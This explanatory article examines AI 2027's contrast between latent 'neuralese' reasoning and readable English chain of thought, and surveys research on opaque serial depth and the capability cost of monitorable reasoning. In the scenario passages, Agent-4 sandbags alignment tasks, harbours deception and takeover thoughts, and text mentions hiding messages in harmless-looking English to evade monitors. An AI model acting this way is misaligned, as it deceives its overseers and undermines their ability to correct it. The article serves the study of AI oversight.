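# Readable reasoning and latent reasoning in AI 2027: how much capability does thinking in English cost?

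## What AI 2027 says Agent-4 has and Safer-1 gives up

*AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario of how artificial intelligence could develop between mid-2025 and about 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that plenty of people talked about some sort of AI takeover without working out what one would look like, so the scenario gives specific months, model names and figures. The dates are less certain than this detail suggests. A November 2025 note on the web edition explains that 2027 was the group's single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

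AI 2027 follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its models to speed up the research behind the next. In autumn 2027, its staff find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. The story then has two endings. In one, the company carries on, and in the other, it slows down, shuts Agent-4 off and builds a replacement, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 is also weaker. It could speed up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. Would research on AI reasoning lead us to expect a gap that large?

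### How a language model passes its work along

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary (perhaps 100,000 of them) a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this loop to produce everything a chatbot writes.

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its own learned settings to compute an update from the vector, then adds the update back in. The running vector at each token's position is called the residual stream, and in a large model it holds several thousand numbers. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. When a layer processes the tenth token,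 attention lets it use what the layers below have computed for the first nine. One trip up the whole stack is called a forward pass.

In this arrangement, information moves from lower layers to higher ones, and attention carries it sideways to later tokens, but nothing carries it back down. If the top layer reaches a useful intermediate result at the tenth token, the bottom layer at the eleventh can use only as much of that result as the token just chosen expresses. A chain of reasoning with more dependent steps than the model has layers must therefore pass through a token at some point.

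Chain of thought uses this detour. It is the text a language model writes while working on a problem and then reads back as input. In a long multiplication, for example, the model writes down the partial products, and later forward passes can build on them. People can read the same text. The model's reasoning is readable if people can follow the text and it reflects what really drives the answer, and a supervisor can then check it for signs of trouble. The second condition is hard to meet, because a model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

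### What Agent-3 gains

In the scenario, OpenBrain's models reason in written English until early 2027. In March, research by thousands of copies of Agent-2 leads to two breakthroughs, and the resulting system is Agent-3.

AI 2027 calls the first breakthrough "neuralese recurrence and memory". Neuralese consists of high-dimensional vectors that a model passes back to itself in place of words. With recurrence, the model feeds its residual stream back into its early layers, so the next pass starts from thousands of numbers instead of a single token. AI 2027 estimates that this carries over 1,000 times more information. Vectors also replace the text notes that older AI agents used as memory. Agent-3's long-term memory is a bundle of vectors, some kept for the length of one task and some shared among many copies. AI 2027 compares a model without neuralese to a person with short-term memory loss,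 who has to write down every thought to know what is going on a few minutes later. Such a person could still do mathematics, but slowly and painfully. Neuralese removes the need to write every thought down.

The second breakthrough is a training method called iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain lets a model spend far more computing power than usual on a problem, keeps its best results, and trains a successor to reach the same results with less computing power. It then repeats the process. Agent-3 has both improvements from the start, and AI 2027 does not say how much of its strength comes from each.

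AI 2027 is also less sure of neuralese than its plot suggests. At the time of writing, no leading company had built it into its best models, as far as its writers knew, and they guessed that the gain was still too small to justify the trouble it causes in training. They forecast that this tradeoff would look much better by April 2027. If it did not, they thought models might instead learn to think in artificial languages that people cannot follow, or training might teach them to write harmless-looking English that carries hidden messages. Either could play the same part in the story. AI 2027 also allows that the first AI systems to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English. In that case, it says, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic.

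### Agent-4 and the measure of its speed

Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. It shares Agent-3's neuralese and pretraining setup (pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text), but has had much more and better training on top. Agent-3 supervises Agent-4, but finds its internal language as incomprehensible as people find Agent-3's. Nobody can read what Agent-4 is planning, so the evidence against it is all indirect. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their scores on some alignment tasks, as one would expect if the copies had been using some of their ability to do the work badly. Probes, which are detectors that researchers train on a model's internal activity, keep registering thoughts of deception and takeover, even during unrelated work. OpenBrain's leadership finds this evidence worrying but circumstantial.

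AI 2027 uses the AI R&D progress multiplier to express how useful a model is. In its example, a multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much AI research progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without. A week of work therefore produces about sixteen months of unaided progress at 70x and less than five months at 20x.

The multiplier measures only progress in algorithms. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its ordinary rate. When Agent-3 speeds up algorithmic progress 4x, overall progress therefore only roughly doubles. The multiplier is also held down by the time that experiments take to run. In September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at about 50 times human speed, each already better at AI research than any person. The multiplier is still only about 50,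 because the company lacks the computing power to run all the experiments the copies could design. A high multiplier also can't last. If the cost of training a GPT-4-class model halves every year at the human pace, it would halve every 3.65 days at 100x, but only until diminishing returns set in.

In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that above roughly 25x, an AI system has substantially better "research taste" than the best human researchers, meaning better judgement about which experiments to run, in what order, and what to learn from each. When experiments are the scarce resource, working faster stops helping, and further gains have to come from better judgement. Agent-4's 70x is well above that threshold, and Safer-1's 20x is a little below it. On this reading, the two models differ in the quality of their judgement as well as in speed.

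### What Safer-1 gives up

In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the evidence about Agent-4, and a joint committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Agent-4 stays in use at first, but OpenBrain locks the shared memory bank, so copies of the model have to write to each other in English. Its researchers then isolate several earlier versions of the model and ask each the same questions. The versions contradict one another, and on that evidence OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

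Of the research agendas that follow, the best funded is "faithful chain of thought". OpenBrain forces its systems to "think in English" as the models of 2025 did, and it does not train the written thoughts to look nice. The second rule is there because a model that earns reward for agreeable-looking thoughts may learn to write agreeable thoughts and do its real planning out of sight. Kokotajlo and colleagues suspect that models this capable would need stronger techniques as well, and a footnote describes how the company builds Safer-1:

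- It starts from Agent-2's pretraining and leaves out the neuralese, both the recurrence and the vector memory.
- It adds paraphrasers, programs that reword the model's text so that a code hidden in the choice of words does not survive.
- For large tasks it uses separate copies of Safer-1 to make a plan, to explain it and to carry it out.

Safer-1 has "just barely" reached 20x when AI 2027 compares it with Agent-4, which is at 70x. According to a footnote, Safer-1 will keep improving with more training and further changes to its architecture. It is still misaligned, because it was trained in mostly the same environment as Agent-4. But people can generally tell what it is thinking by reading its chain of thought, and any substantial plot would show up there.

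Researchers try out different training environments on Safer-1 and read its reasoning to see which of the intended goals and principles it has adopted. By January 2028 they have used this method to build Safer-2, which has a similar architecture, is just as readable, and has the right goals. According to another footnote, Safer-2 performs about as well as Agent-4 did in October. In the story, then, a system that thinks in English roughly matches the best neuralese system from three months earlier.

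OpenBrain then drops the restriction. Safer-3, in February 2028, has a more advanced architecture similar to Agent-4's. Human overseers can no longer follow its reasoning, so OpenBrain relies on Safer-2, which can, to check it. Safer-3 reaches 200x, partly because OpenBrain has more hardware. The government has had OpenBrain's American rivals sell the company most of their computing power, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI-relevant supply from 20% to 50%.

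| Model | When | How it reasons | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Written text | 3x |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Text and neuralese | 4x at first, 10x by June, 25x by August |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Neuralese that Agent-3 cannot read | 50x, later 70x |
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | Written English | 20x |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Written English | No figure; roughly equal to Agent-4 in October |
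| Safer-3 | February 2028 | Architecture like Agent-4's, readable to Safer-2 | 200x |

OpenBrain accepts a weaker model for about three months while it learns how to train a trustworthy one. It goes back to the stronger design once it has a trusted system that can read that design's reasoning. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment, and they do not offer it as a plan.

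### How much of the gap is due to English

The multipliers are based on a separate forecast of how fast AI research would accelerate, and Kokotajlo and colleagues call them highly uncertain. AI 2027 gives no calculation for the drop from 70x to 20x. The drop is a guess by well-informed people about what a company would lose if it made its best model think in words.

Some readers think the guess overestimates readable models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, argues that systems reasoning in written text are unlikely even to become superhuman coders, a stage the scenario reaches with Agent-3, and that the slowdown ending would therefore need an as yet unknown architecture. The argument is based on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. The post estimates that reinforcement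 learning, the trial-and-error phase of training, can make the tasks a model can complete at most 20 times longer. A superhuman coder would then need a far stronger pretrained model. The post estimates that training one would take around 5,000 trillion tokens of text, and that this is many times more than anyone could collect.

This is weak evidence about English as a medium for reasoning. The post used measurements from mid-2025, when progress on METR's tasks seemed to be slowing slightly, but "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) later reported a doubling time of only 89 days since 2024. More fundamentally, a shortage of training text would also hold back a model that reasons in vectors, and the post gives no reason to think that neuralese would avoid this problem.

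The scenario's own comparison doesn't isolate the effect of neuralese either. Safer-1 also differs from Agent-4 in its pretraining, the paraphrasers, the way it divides up large tasks and the single month its makers had to build it. Any of these could account for part of the gap between Safer-1's 20x and Agent-4's 70x. Agent-2 has the same pretraining as Safer-1 and also lacks neuralese, yet it begins 2027 at 3x. Between January and October, then, OpenBrain achieves a nearly sevenfold improvement in a model that thinks in text, without adding latent reasoning to that model.

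Research can provide evidence about a narrower quantity, the capability penalty. This is how much capability a model loses by reasoning in readable text, compared with the best latent design given the same resources.

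## What counts as latent reasoning, and how a penalty is measured

A definition of latent reasoning has to depend on what a model carries from one reasoning step to the next. The presence of vectors that nobody can simply read isn't enough, because every language model computes with them.

### Four ways to carry a thought forward

A model that uses continuous thoughts passes a vector from one reasoning step to the next, rather than a token as in written chain of thought. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) formally defines the process. The model reads the question *x* and any earlier thoughts, *e*₁ to *e*ₜ, and produces a final vector *h*ₜ. The next thought is *e*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*h*ₜ), where *g* either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a learned transformation. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to choosing tokens and writes its answer. Coconut, a system from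 Meta, is the best-known example.

Looped models such as Huginn and Ouro also pass a vector, but only for a limited number of loops. They run the same layers several times on one token, feeding the result of each loop into the next, and then produce output as usual.

Latent memory consists of vectors that a system stores and reads later. The same model may read them after a few thousand more tokens or while working on another task, or a different copy of the model may read them.

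*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) sorts these designs by direction. Vertical recurrence repeats layers to add depth at one point in the text, while horizontal recurrence carries a hidden state along the text. A system can do both. The model in *BDH-CQ* (2026) writes information about a task into a recurrent memory as it reads, then applies that information through latent computation. The neuralese in AI 2027 also combines the two, through its recurrence and vector memory.

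### A test for latent reasoning

A prediction market offers a usable test for latent reasoning, since strangers have to be able to apply its definition. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, set up several markets on how AI systems will reason. In *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?*, a model counts as using neuralese if some activation (a vector computed inside the network) can pass through at least part of the network an arbitrary number of times without becoming a discrete state such as a token.

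Under the market's rules, a model that feeds vectors back into its earlier layers counts as using latent reasoning, even if it also writes tokens. The rules exclude any model whose every loop goes through tokens, including when nobody can understand those tokens.

The definition therefore includes continuous thoughts but not written chain of thought. It also excludes a model that always loops four times, because the number of loops is fixed. Huginn is harder to classify because its user can raise the number of loops at run time. Latent memory counts if the system can read its stored vectors, process them and write the results back, because it can then repeat the cycle for as long as it runs.

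### Hard cases

Ordinary transformers cache the vectors each layer computed for earlier tokens, to avoid recomputing them, and attention reads from this cache. The cached vectors never become tokens, so the cache resembles latent memory, but information in it can only move to higher layers. For example, what layer 30 stored at the tenth token enters the eleventh token's computation at layer 30, and the twelfth token can use the result only from layer 31 onwards. Each such step uses up a layer, so once the computation reaches the top layer, it can continue only through a token.

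Looped models can lose this protection through an engineering shortcut. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post on LessWrong, describes a model that loops up to ten times per token but whose cache holds only five loops. The sixth loop overwrites what the first loop stored, so the next token's first loop can read a result from the previous token's sixth. This passes information from a later loop back to an earlier one, and it can happen again at every token. Each token still gets at most ten loops, but the chain of hidden computation can grow as long as the text, so this model meets the definition.

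Filler tokens are another way for a model to reason without putting the reasoning into words. The model prints dots, or counts upwards, before it answers. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, the prompt told models to answer a mathematics problem immediately after a sequence of numbers from 1 to *N*, without writing any reasoning. The numbers gave the models extra space to process the problem. Models can use filler positions to compute their answers. *Reading Between the Dots* tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on fact retrieval, arithmetic and string manipulation. Transplanting the cached vectors at the filler positions from one example to another swapped the models' answers.

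Even so, filler does not count as latent reasoning under the test. A dot carries no result into the next forward pass, so a chain of dependent steps must still fit within the model's layers. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* compares filler to making each layer larger, and chain of thought to adding layers. The number of layers still limits how many steps fit into one pass, but larger layers can help indirectly by reducing how many layers each step needs. If spreading the work over many positions cuts a step from six layers to three, twice as many steps fit.

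Some methods blend several tokens instead of choosing one. Every token has an embedding, the vector that represents it when it enters the model. If the model gives "seven" a probability of 70% and "eight" 30%, these methods feed back a mixture of the two embeddings in those proportions. The mixture is a continuous vector, so these methods count as latent reasoning.

Researchers disagree about whether people could read such a mixture. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats it as interpretable because it is made of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. The paper also cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that only a few lines of reasoning matter in practice. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) treats it as opaque because pretraining never includes blended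 embeddings and a sum of several words has no clear counterpart in language. Both positions are reasonable for a model that starts using mixtures without further training. The case for readability would weaken if a company then trained the model to make its mixtures more useful, because nothing would keep a mixture's meaning tied to the meanings of its tokens.

Read literally, the definition is too broad, because it includes state-space models such as Mamba, which are more sensibly grouped with ordinary transformers than with Coconut. Each layer of these models keeps a running state and updates it at every token, so the state goes through as many updates as there are tokens. But the state passes only to the same layer at the next token, never to a lower one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the longest hidden path in a network with recurrent layers of this general kind grows with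 the number of layers plus the number of tokens, whereas with continuous thoughts it grows with the product of the two. Mamba's path is shorter still, because a computer can work out all its updates in parallel, which adds only logarithmic depth. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. They say much the same of Kimi K3, which uses a related mechanism, though they find its extra depth somewhat concerning.

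Text diffusion models start with a block of random or masked tokens and repeatedly revise the whole block. If only tokens pass from one revision to the next, the model is not reasoning latently. But Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma also passes along a vector for each position, which is a weighted mixture of token embeddings. It can revise a block up to 48 times before the text is final, so it resembles a looped model with up to 48 loops.

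Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, tested how much DiffusionGemma needs these vectors. At every revision they cut each mixture down to its eight most likely tokens, or to tokens with a probability of at least 3%. Scores on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks stayed the same. Most of the tokens above the 3% threshold were guesses at the final text at that position or close by. The remaining tokens kept their probabilities, so the restricted model still passed on somewhat more information than plain text would. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if an intermediate guess changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model changed its answer but not why.

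A model's written reasoning may drift into private shorthand. Schulz notes that OpenAI's o3 already used familiar terms in non-standard ways. Such shorthand is not latent reasoning, because every step still goes through tokens, but it isn't readable either. The same is true when researchers train a model to think in newly invented tokens. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a system that converts its activations into long passages of text and then converts them back. Every step would pass through discrete tokens, but the system would still be reasoning in vectors. To exclude such systems, they count a token as a readable checkpoint only if the model learned to use it from human-understandable material and nobody has since modified the model to treat it as another kind of data.

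### Opaque serial depth

The test gives a yes-or-no answer, but a model that loops four times differs from one that loops forty. Opaque serial depth measures this difference as the longest run of sequential computation a model can do before its state must pass through readable text.

A model with 80 layers that reasons for 10,000 steps can perform 80 × 10,000 = 800,000 layer computations in sequence, each depending on the one before. This is true whether it reasons in text or in continuous thoughts. The two designs differ in how many of these computations run before a person can see any of the reasoning.

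| Design | Sequential layer steps | Longest unreadable stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 800,000 | 80 |
| Looped model, four loops per token | 3,200,000 | 320 |
| Continuous thoughts | 800,000 | 800,000 |

Latent memory has no row because its depth depends on how long the system runs. Suppose the 80-layer model thinks in text but reads a vector memory at the start of each task and rewrites it at the end. A hidden chain could be 80 × 500 = 40,000 layer steps long after 500 tasks, and 400,000 after 5,000 tasks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the size of the model and the length of its text set no upper limit on the chain's length in this case.

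Counting layers gives a rough comparison, but engineers can disagree about what a layer is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a stricter measure from complexity theory. They represent the model as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, mark the points that people can read, and find the longest path between marked points. Independent operations can happen at the same time, so they do not lengthen the path. For example, adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on.

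Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17), with each logarithm rounded up.

If the 80-layer model uses vectors of 8,192 numbers, a text of 10,000 tokens gives 80 × (52 + 14 + 17) = 6,640 steps. Continuous thoughts would multiply this by 10,000, to about 66 million. In an ordinary transformer, longer texts barely increase the total, because doubling the text length *S* adds only one step per layer.

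The absolute figures depend heavily on how depth is calculated. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of at most 4,490. Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 for the same model, because they allow more powerful operations and merge more of them. They recommend that companies report the depth of a secret model as a multiple of a known model's depth, using the same method for both.

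Deciding what counts as readable can matter even more. DiffusionGemma's depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model at the maximum of 48 revisions if the vectors between revisions are unreadable, but 1.1 times if they are readable. Engels and colleagues argue for the lower figure based on their experiment, but warn that it may not hold for models with other designs or much more reinforcement learning. Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as deep anyway.

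By either count, ordinary scaling adds depth slowly. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if past trends continue, the depth of standard transformers will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Looping an existing model twice would double its depth immediately, and 10,000 continuous thoughts would increase it by a factor of thousands.

Greater depth does not necessarily make a model more capable. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a repeated normalisation procedure accounts for about 12,200 units of depth, although each run processes only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure. Even depth that a model could use for reasoning may bring little benefit. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that extra loops only marginally improved Huginn's results on grade-school mathematics, and that it remained far behind models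 that reasoned in writing. Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on hidden computation, so performance experiments are needed to show whether models benefit from more of it.

### What to hold equal when measuring a penalty

Schulz uses the phrase "monitorability tax" for the training efficiency or performance that developers might lose by keeping reasoning open to inspection. These are two different measures of the penalty, and experiments use at least four.

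- **Accuracy at equal training compute:** give both designs the same computing budget for training, then compare their scores.
- **Accuracy at equal parameters:** compare models with the same number of learned values, whatever it cost to train them.
- **Cost or delay per answer at equal accuracy:** find settings at which both score the same, then compare how much computing power or time each answer takes.
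- **Calendar time:** ask how much later the readable design reaches a level that the latent design has already reached.

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. A company starts training two 10-billion-parameter models on identical clusters on 1 January. One reasons in writing and the other in continuous thoughts, which are vectors. The writing model scores 80% on a mathematics test after one month. The vector model is harder to train and takes three months to reach 80%, by which time the writing model would score 84% if its training continued. To score 80%, the writing model needs 1,000 tokens per problem, while the vector model needs 200 thoughts. Each token or thought takes 20 milliseconds.

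| Measure | Writing model | Vector model | Penalty for writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after three months' training each | 84% | 80% | None, 4 points better |
| Accuracy at 10 billion parameters, one month's training against three | 80% | 80% | None |
| Time per answer at 80% accuracy | 20 seconds | 4 seconds | Five times slower |
| Date of first reaching 80% | End of January | End of March | None, two months earlier |

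A paper on these two models could truthfully report that latent reasoning is five times faster, makes no difference, or is worse. Which result matters depends on what is scarce. A company with plenty of time for each answer would choose the writing model, but one that wants to run as many AI researchers as possible on a fixed number of chips might prefer the vector model, because each chip would produce five times as many answers.

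AI 2027 uses two of these measures without separating them. The drop from 70x to 20x is a difference in capability at one moment, while the three months before Safer-2 reaches roughly Agent-4's level are a delay. If progress is fast enough, a large gap in capability can correspond to a short delay.

Comparing models with equal parameter counts requires care when one of them is looped. A 20-layer model that loops four times does about as much computation per token as an 80-layer model without loops, but has only about a quarter as many parameters in its layers. If the looped model beats an ordinary 20-layer model, part of the gain may come from the extra computation, which the ordinary model could have used to write more tokens.

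The choice of baseline also matters. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* notes that most studies compare their models with language models that do no explicit reasoning, rather than with other latent reasoning models. Beating such a baseline shows that latent steps are useful, but showing that readable reasoning carries a penalty requires a comparison with a model trained equally well to reason in text.

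Engels and colleagues' experiment with DiffusionGemma avoids several of these problems. They changed what passed between revisions inside one trained model, so both conditions had the same training and parameters, and they found no measurable loss. But that result applies to a model whose training kept its vectors close to ordinary tokens. A model trained from the start to use vectors for information that is hard to put into words could lose far more if its developers removed the vectors.

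## Does forcing thoughts through words limit reasoning?

AI 2027 bases its forecast about neuralese on an argument about bandwidth, the amount of information that one forward pass can hand to the next. The forum post *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes the passage, which comes down to five steps:

1. Hard problems need more dependent steps than a model can fit into one forward pass.
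2. Only tokens carry results from late layers back to early ones.
3. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits.
4. A residual-stream vector holds over 1,000 times more.
5. A model that passes back the vector instead of the token should therefore be more capable.

Another post, *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, gives this loss of information as its first reason to expect a switch. It describes information being lost twice, first when the model turns its final vector into token probabilities and again when only one token is kept.

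### How much a token carries

The arithmetic is right. A token holds about as much information as one 16-bit number, so a vector of 8,192 such numbers, or 131,072 bits, holds about 7,900 times as much as a token. The bottleneck limits how much each pass can add to a chain of thought, but a long chain can still hold a great deal. At 10,000 tokens, its ceiling is about 166,000 bits, which is more than the vector holds.

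Real tokens fall far short of 16.6 bits. The information in a token depends on how uncertain the model was before choosing it, which researchers measure as entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log₂ *p*(*v*), summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary.

The entropy of a token, meaning the average information it carries, reaches 16.6 bits only if all 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. It is 1 bit if two tokens have a 50% chance each, and 0.08 bits if one has a 99% chance and the other 1%. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) gives the example of "Let me reconsider", where the remaining tokens carry almost no information once a model has begun the phrase. In the reasoning traces examined in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.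 According to *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), low-entropy tokens mostly finish a word or a sentence, while the highest-entropy tokens link one piece of reasoning to the next and often determine its direction.

Even the uncertain tokens are a mixed group. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) puts them at roughly 20% of all tokens, mostly connectives such as "wait" and "thus". It also points out that a line like "Wait, let me reconsider: the total is 12" involves deciding to turn back, choosing the words to say so, and settling on 12. A single entropy figure doesn't separate these choices.

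A token's low entropy doesn't necessarily mean the bottleneck is much worse than AI 2027 claims, because entropy measures surprise, and a token can be useful without being surprising. Suppose a model has worked out that 17 × 24 = 408 and is 99.9% sure. The token "408" then has almost no entropy, but writing it down still helps, since the bottom layers at the next position can start from 408 without repeating the multiplication. If a model produces continuous thoughts without any random choice, every vector has zero entropy given the question, however many numbers it contains. Entropy is therefore a poor measure of how much progress a reasoning step makes, whether in words or in vectors.

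A model may not use all of a vector's capacity. On the research page *Language Mixers IV*, small models learned to regenerate 512 or more tokens, with some errors, from a single token's embedding, but they were trained only to do that. Coconut isn't trained specifically to preserve information, and *Why Limit the Residual Stream to Layers and Not Tokens?* (2026) found that its new thoughts progressively overwrite the results of earlier ones.

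The savings in practice are also much smaller than the capacity ratio. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. By AI 2027's method, each vector holds nearly 800 times as much information as a token. *Reflections on Neuralese* reports that after GPT-2 small learned to reason in vectors, it needed between a third and a tenth as many steps for roughly the same performance. According to the post, practical systems will probably fall short of the theoretical ratio for many reasons.

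Another argument is that some thoughts have no good wording. *Reflections on Neuralese* notes that the embeddings of real tokens are scattered thinly through a huge space, so a useful concept could be easy to express as a vector but hard to express as a token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* suggests that latent models might find lines of reasoning that have no natural expression in language. This is plausible, but a concept that has no word of its own can often be put into a sentence, which makes the text longer.

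### What models can do without writing

Researchers can test how much reasoning a model can do in one forward pass by making it answer immediately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Because the facts were invented, the models couldn't have memorised the combined answers. They failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was real.

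Newer models do better on real facts. Redwood Research's *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop* tested models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, without writing anything in between. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of these two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones. Claude Opus 4, which did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, answered 31% and 7%. Adding a third step cut Gemini 3 Pro's score by nearly half and Opus 4's by more than three quarters. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may have improved.

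AI 2027 is therefore right that hard problems need more than a single pass through the model. But this only shows that a model needs some way to loop, and writing already provides one. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) formalizes this with a simplified transformer in which only a limited amount of information can pass between one part of the text and another. Some problems need more of this bandwidth as they get larger. With a chain of thought and enough reasoning tokens, however, the model can break any problem a computer can solve into steps that each need only a constant amount. In this account, limited bandwidth makes reasoning longer, and some problems could need an enormous number of tokens.

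### What attention already carries

Only tokens carry results back down to the early layers, but the model can also read the vectors it cached for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to rebuild its understanding of a problem from one token at a time. If each of 80 layers stores 2,048 numbers per token, the cache holds 163,840 numbers per token, twenty times as many as an 8,192-number residual-stream vector.

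A written token therefore doesn't have to summarise everything the model has worked out. The model can write a word like "so" and continue reasoning while attention retrieves the details. The filler-token experiments support this, because their visible text contained none of the model's working.

A text model still has to write down a finished result before its early layers can use it. Latent reasoning can send the result back to those layers without choosing a token. Whether this helps depends on how many steps it saves, which theorists have tried to work out for particular kinds of problem.

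### Following several paths at once

A vector could save steps by holding several possibilities at once. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove that continuous thoughts can do this on graph reachability. The model receives a set of points joined by one-way arrows, a starting point and two candidate destinations, and must identify which destination can be reached from the start by following the arrows.

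Take a graph with the arrows A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and G→H. The model starts at A and must choose between F and H. Each point has its own vector, written **u** with the point's name, and all these vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. After *c* steps, the continuous thought is

**t**(*c*) = (1/√*N*) × the sum of **u**(*v*) over all points *v* within *c* arrows of A,

where *N* is the number of points in the sum. Dividing by √*N* keeps the length of the thought at one.

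| Thought | Points it contains | Weight of each point |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 1/√3 = 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 1/√5 = 0.45 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 1/√6 = 0.41 |

A two-layer transformer is enough. The first layer collects the two ends of each arrow at one position. In the second layer, the current thought attends to arrows that start from a point it already contains and adds the points they lead to. For instance, the thought containing A, B and C matches B→D and C→E, but not G→H. A filter then removes small weights on other points and evens out the remaining weights. After three thoughts, F has a weight of 0.41 and H has a weight of zero, so the model answers F.

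A model that writes one point at a time has to choose between B and C. If it chooses C, it reaches F in three steps, as fast as the continuous version. If it chooses B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back. The detour adds only a few steps here, but in a graph with many branches there are more wrong turns to take.

According to the theorem, the number of thoughts needed grows with the graph's diameter, which is the length of the shortest route between its two most distant points. In the best result known for text, a model of fixed depth uses on the order of *n*² steps for *n* points. For 100 points and a diameter of 5, that means about 5 thoughts compared with something like 10,000 tokens. Nobody has proved that text needs so many, and Zhu and colleagues leave that proof to future work, so a text method that uses far fewer steps might exist.

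The construction also needs very long vectors. Each token needs a direction perpendicular to all the others, so the vector must be at least as long as the vocabulary, and the proof uses three blocks of that length. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is 300,000 numbers instead of 8,192. Zhu and colleagues note that nearly perpendicular directions would fit in a shorter vector. But those directions would overlap slightly, and the more points a thought contained, the harder it would be to tell those points apart.

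Zhu and colleagues chose the model's settings by hand to prove that a solution exists. *Emergence of Superposition*, a follow-up by the same group (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), examines whether training would find it. That depends on how strongly a thought attends to arrows that start from points it contains. If the attention is too weak, the model guesses. If it is too strong, points with many incoming arrows take most of the weight, and the model may lose the right path. The group proves that under mild conditions this strength rises during training and then levels off, which leaves several paths with comparable weights.

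The proof covers a much simplified model. It assumes that the first layer has already learned to copy and that the thoughts from earlier training stages are correct, and it replaces the usual attention formula with a linear one. Small experiments fit the theory. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, a two-layer model with continuous thoughts was nearly always right on logic puzzles that need three or four steps. A two-layer model that reasoned in text scored about 75%, no better than one that didn't reason, and a twelve-layer text model scored 83%. However, the text models had learned from examples that always took the best route, so they had not seen how to recover from a wrong turn. Experiments are needed to find out whether larger models trained on ordinary problems also search in parallel.

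### Parallel steps and random choices

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) extends the comparison to any calculation that breaks down into small operations. Adding 16 numbers takes 15 additions, but a computer that adds them in pairs needs only four rounds, so the calculation has a size of about 15 and a depth of 4. Xu and Sato prove that a model reasoning in text can do such a calculation in a number of steps proportional to its size, while looped models and models that use continuous thoughts need only a number proportional to its depth.

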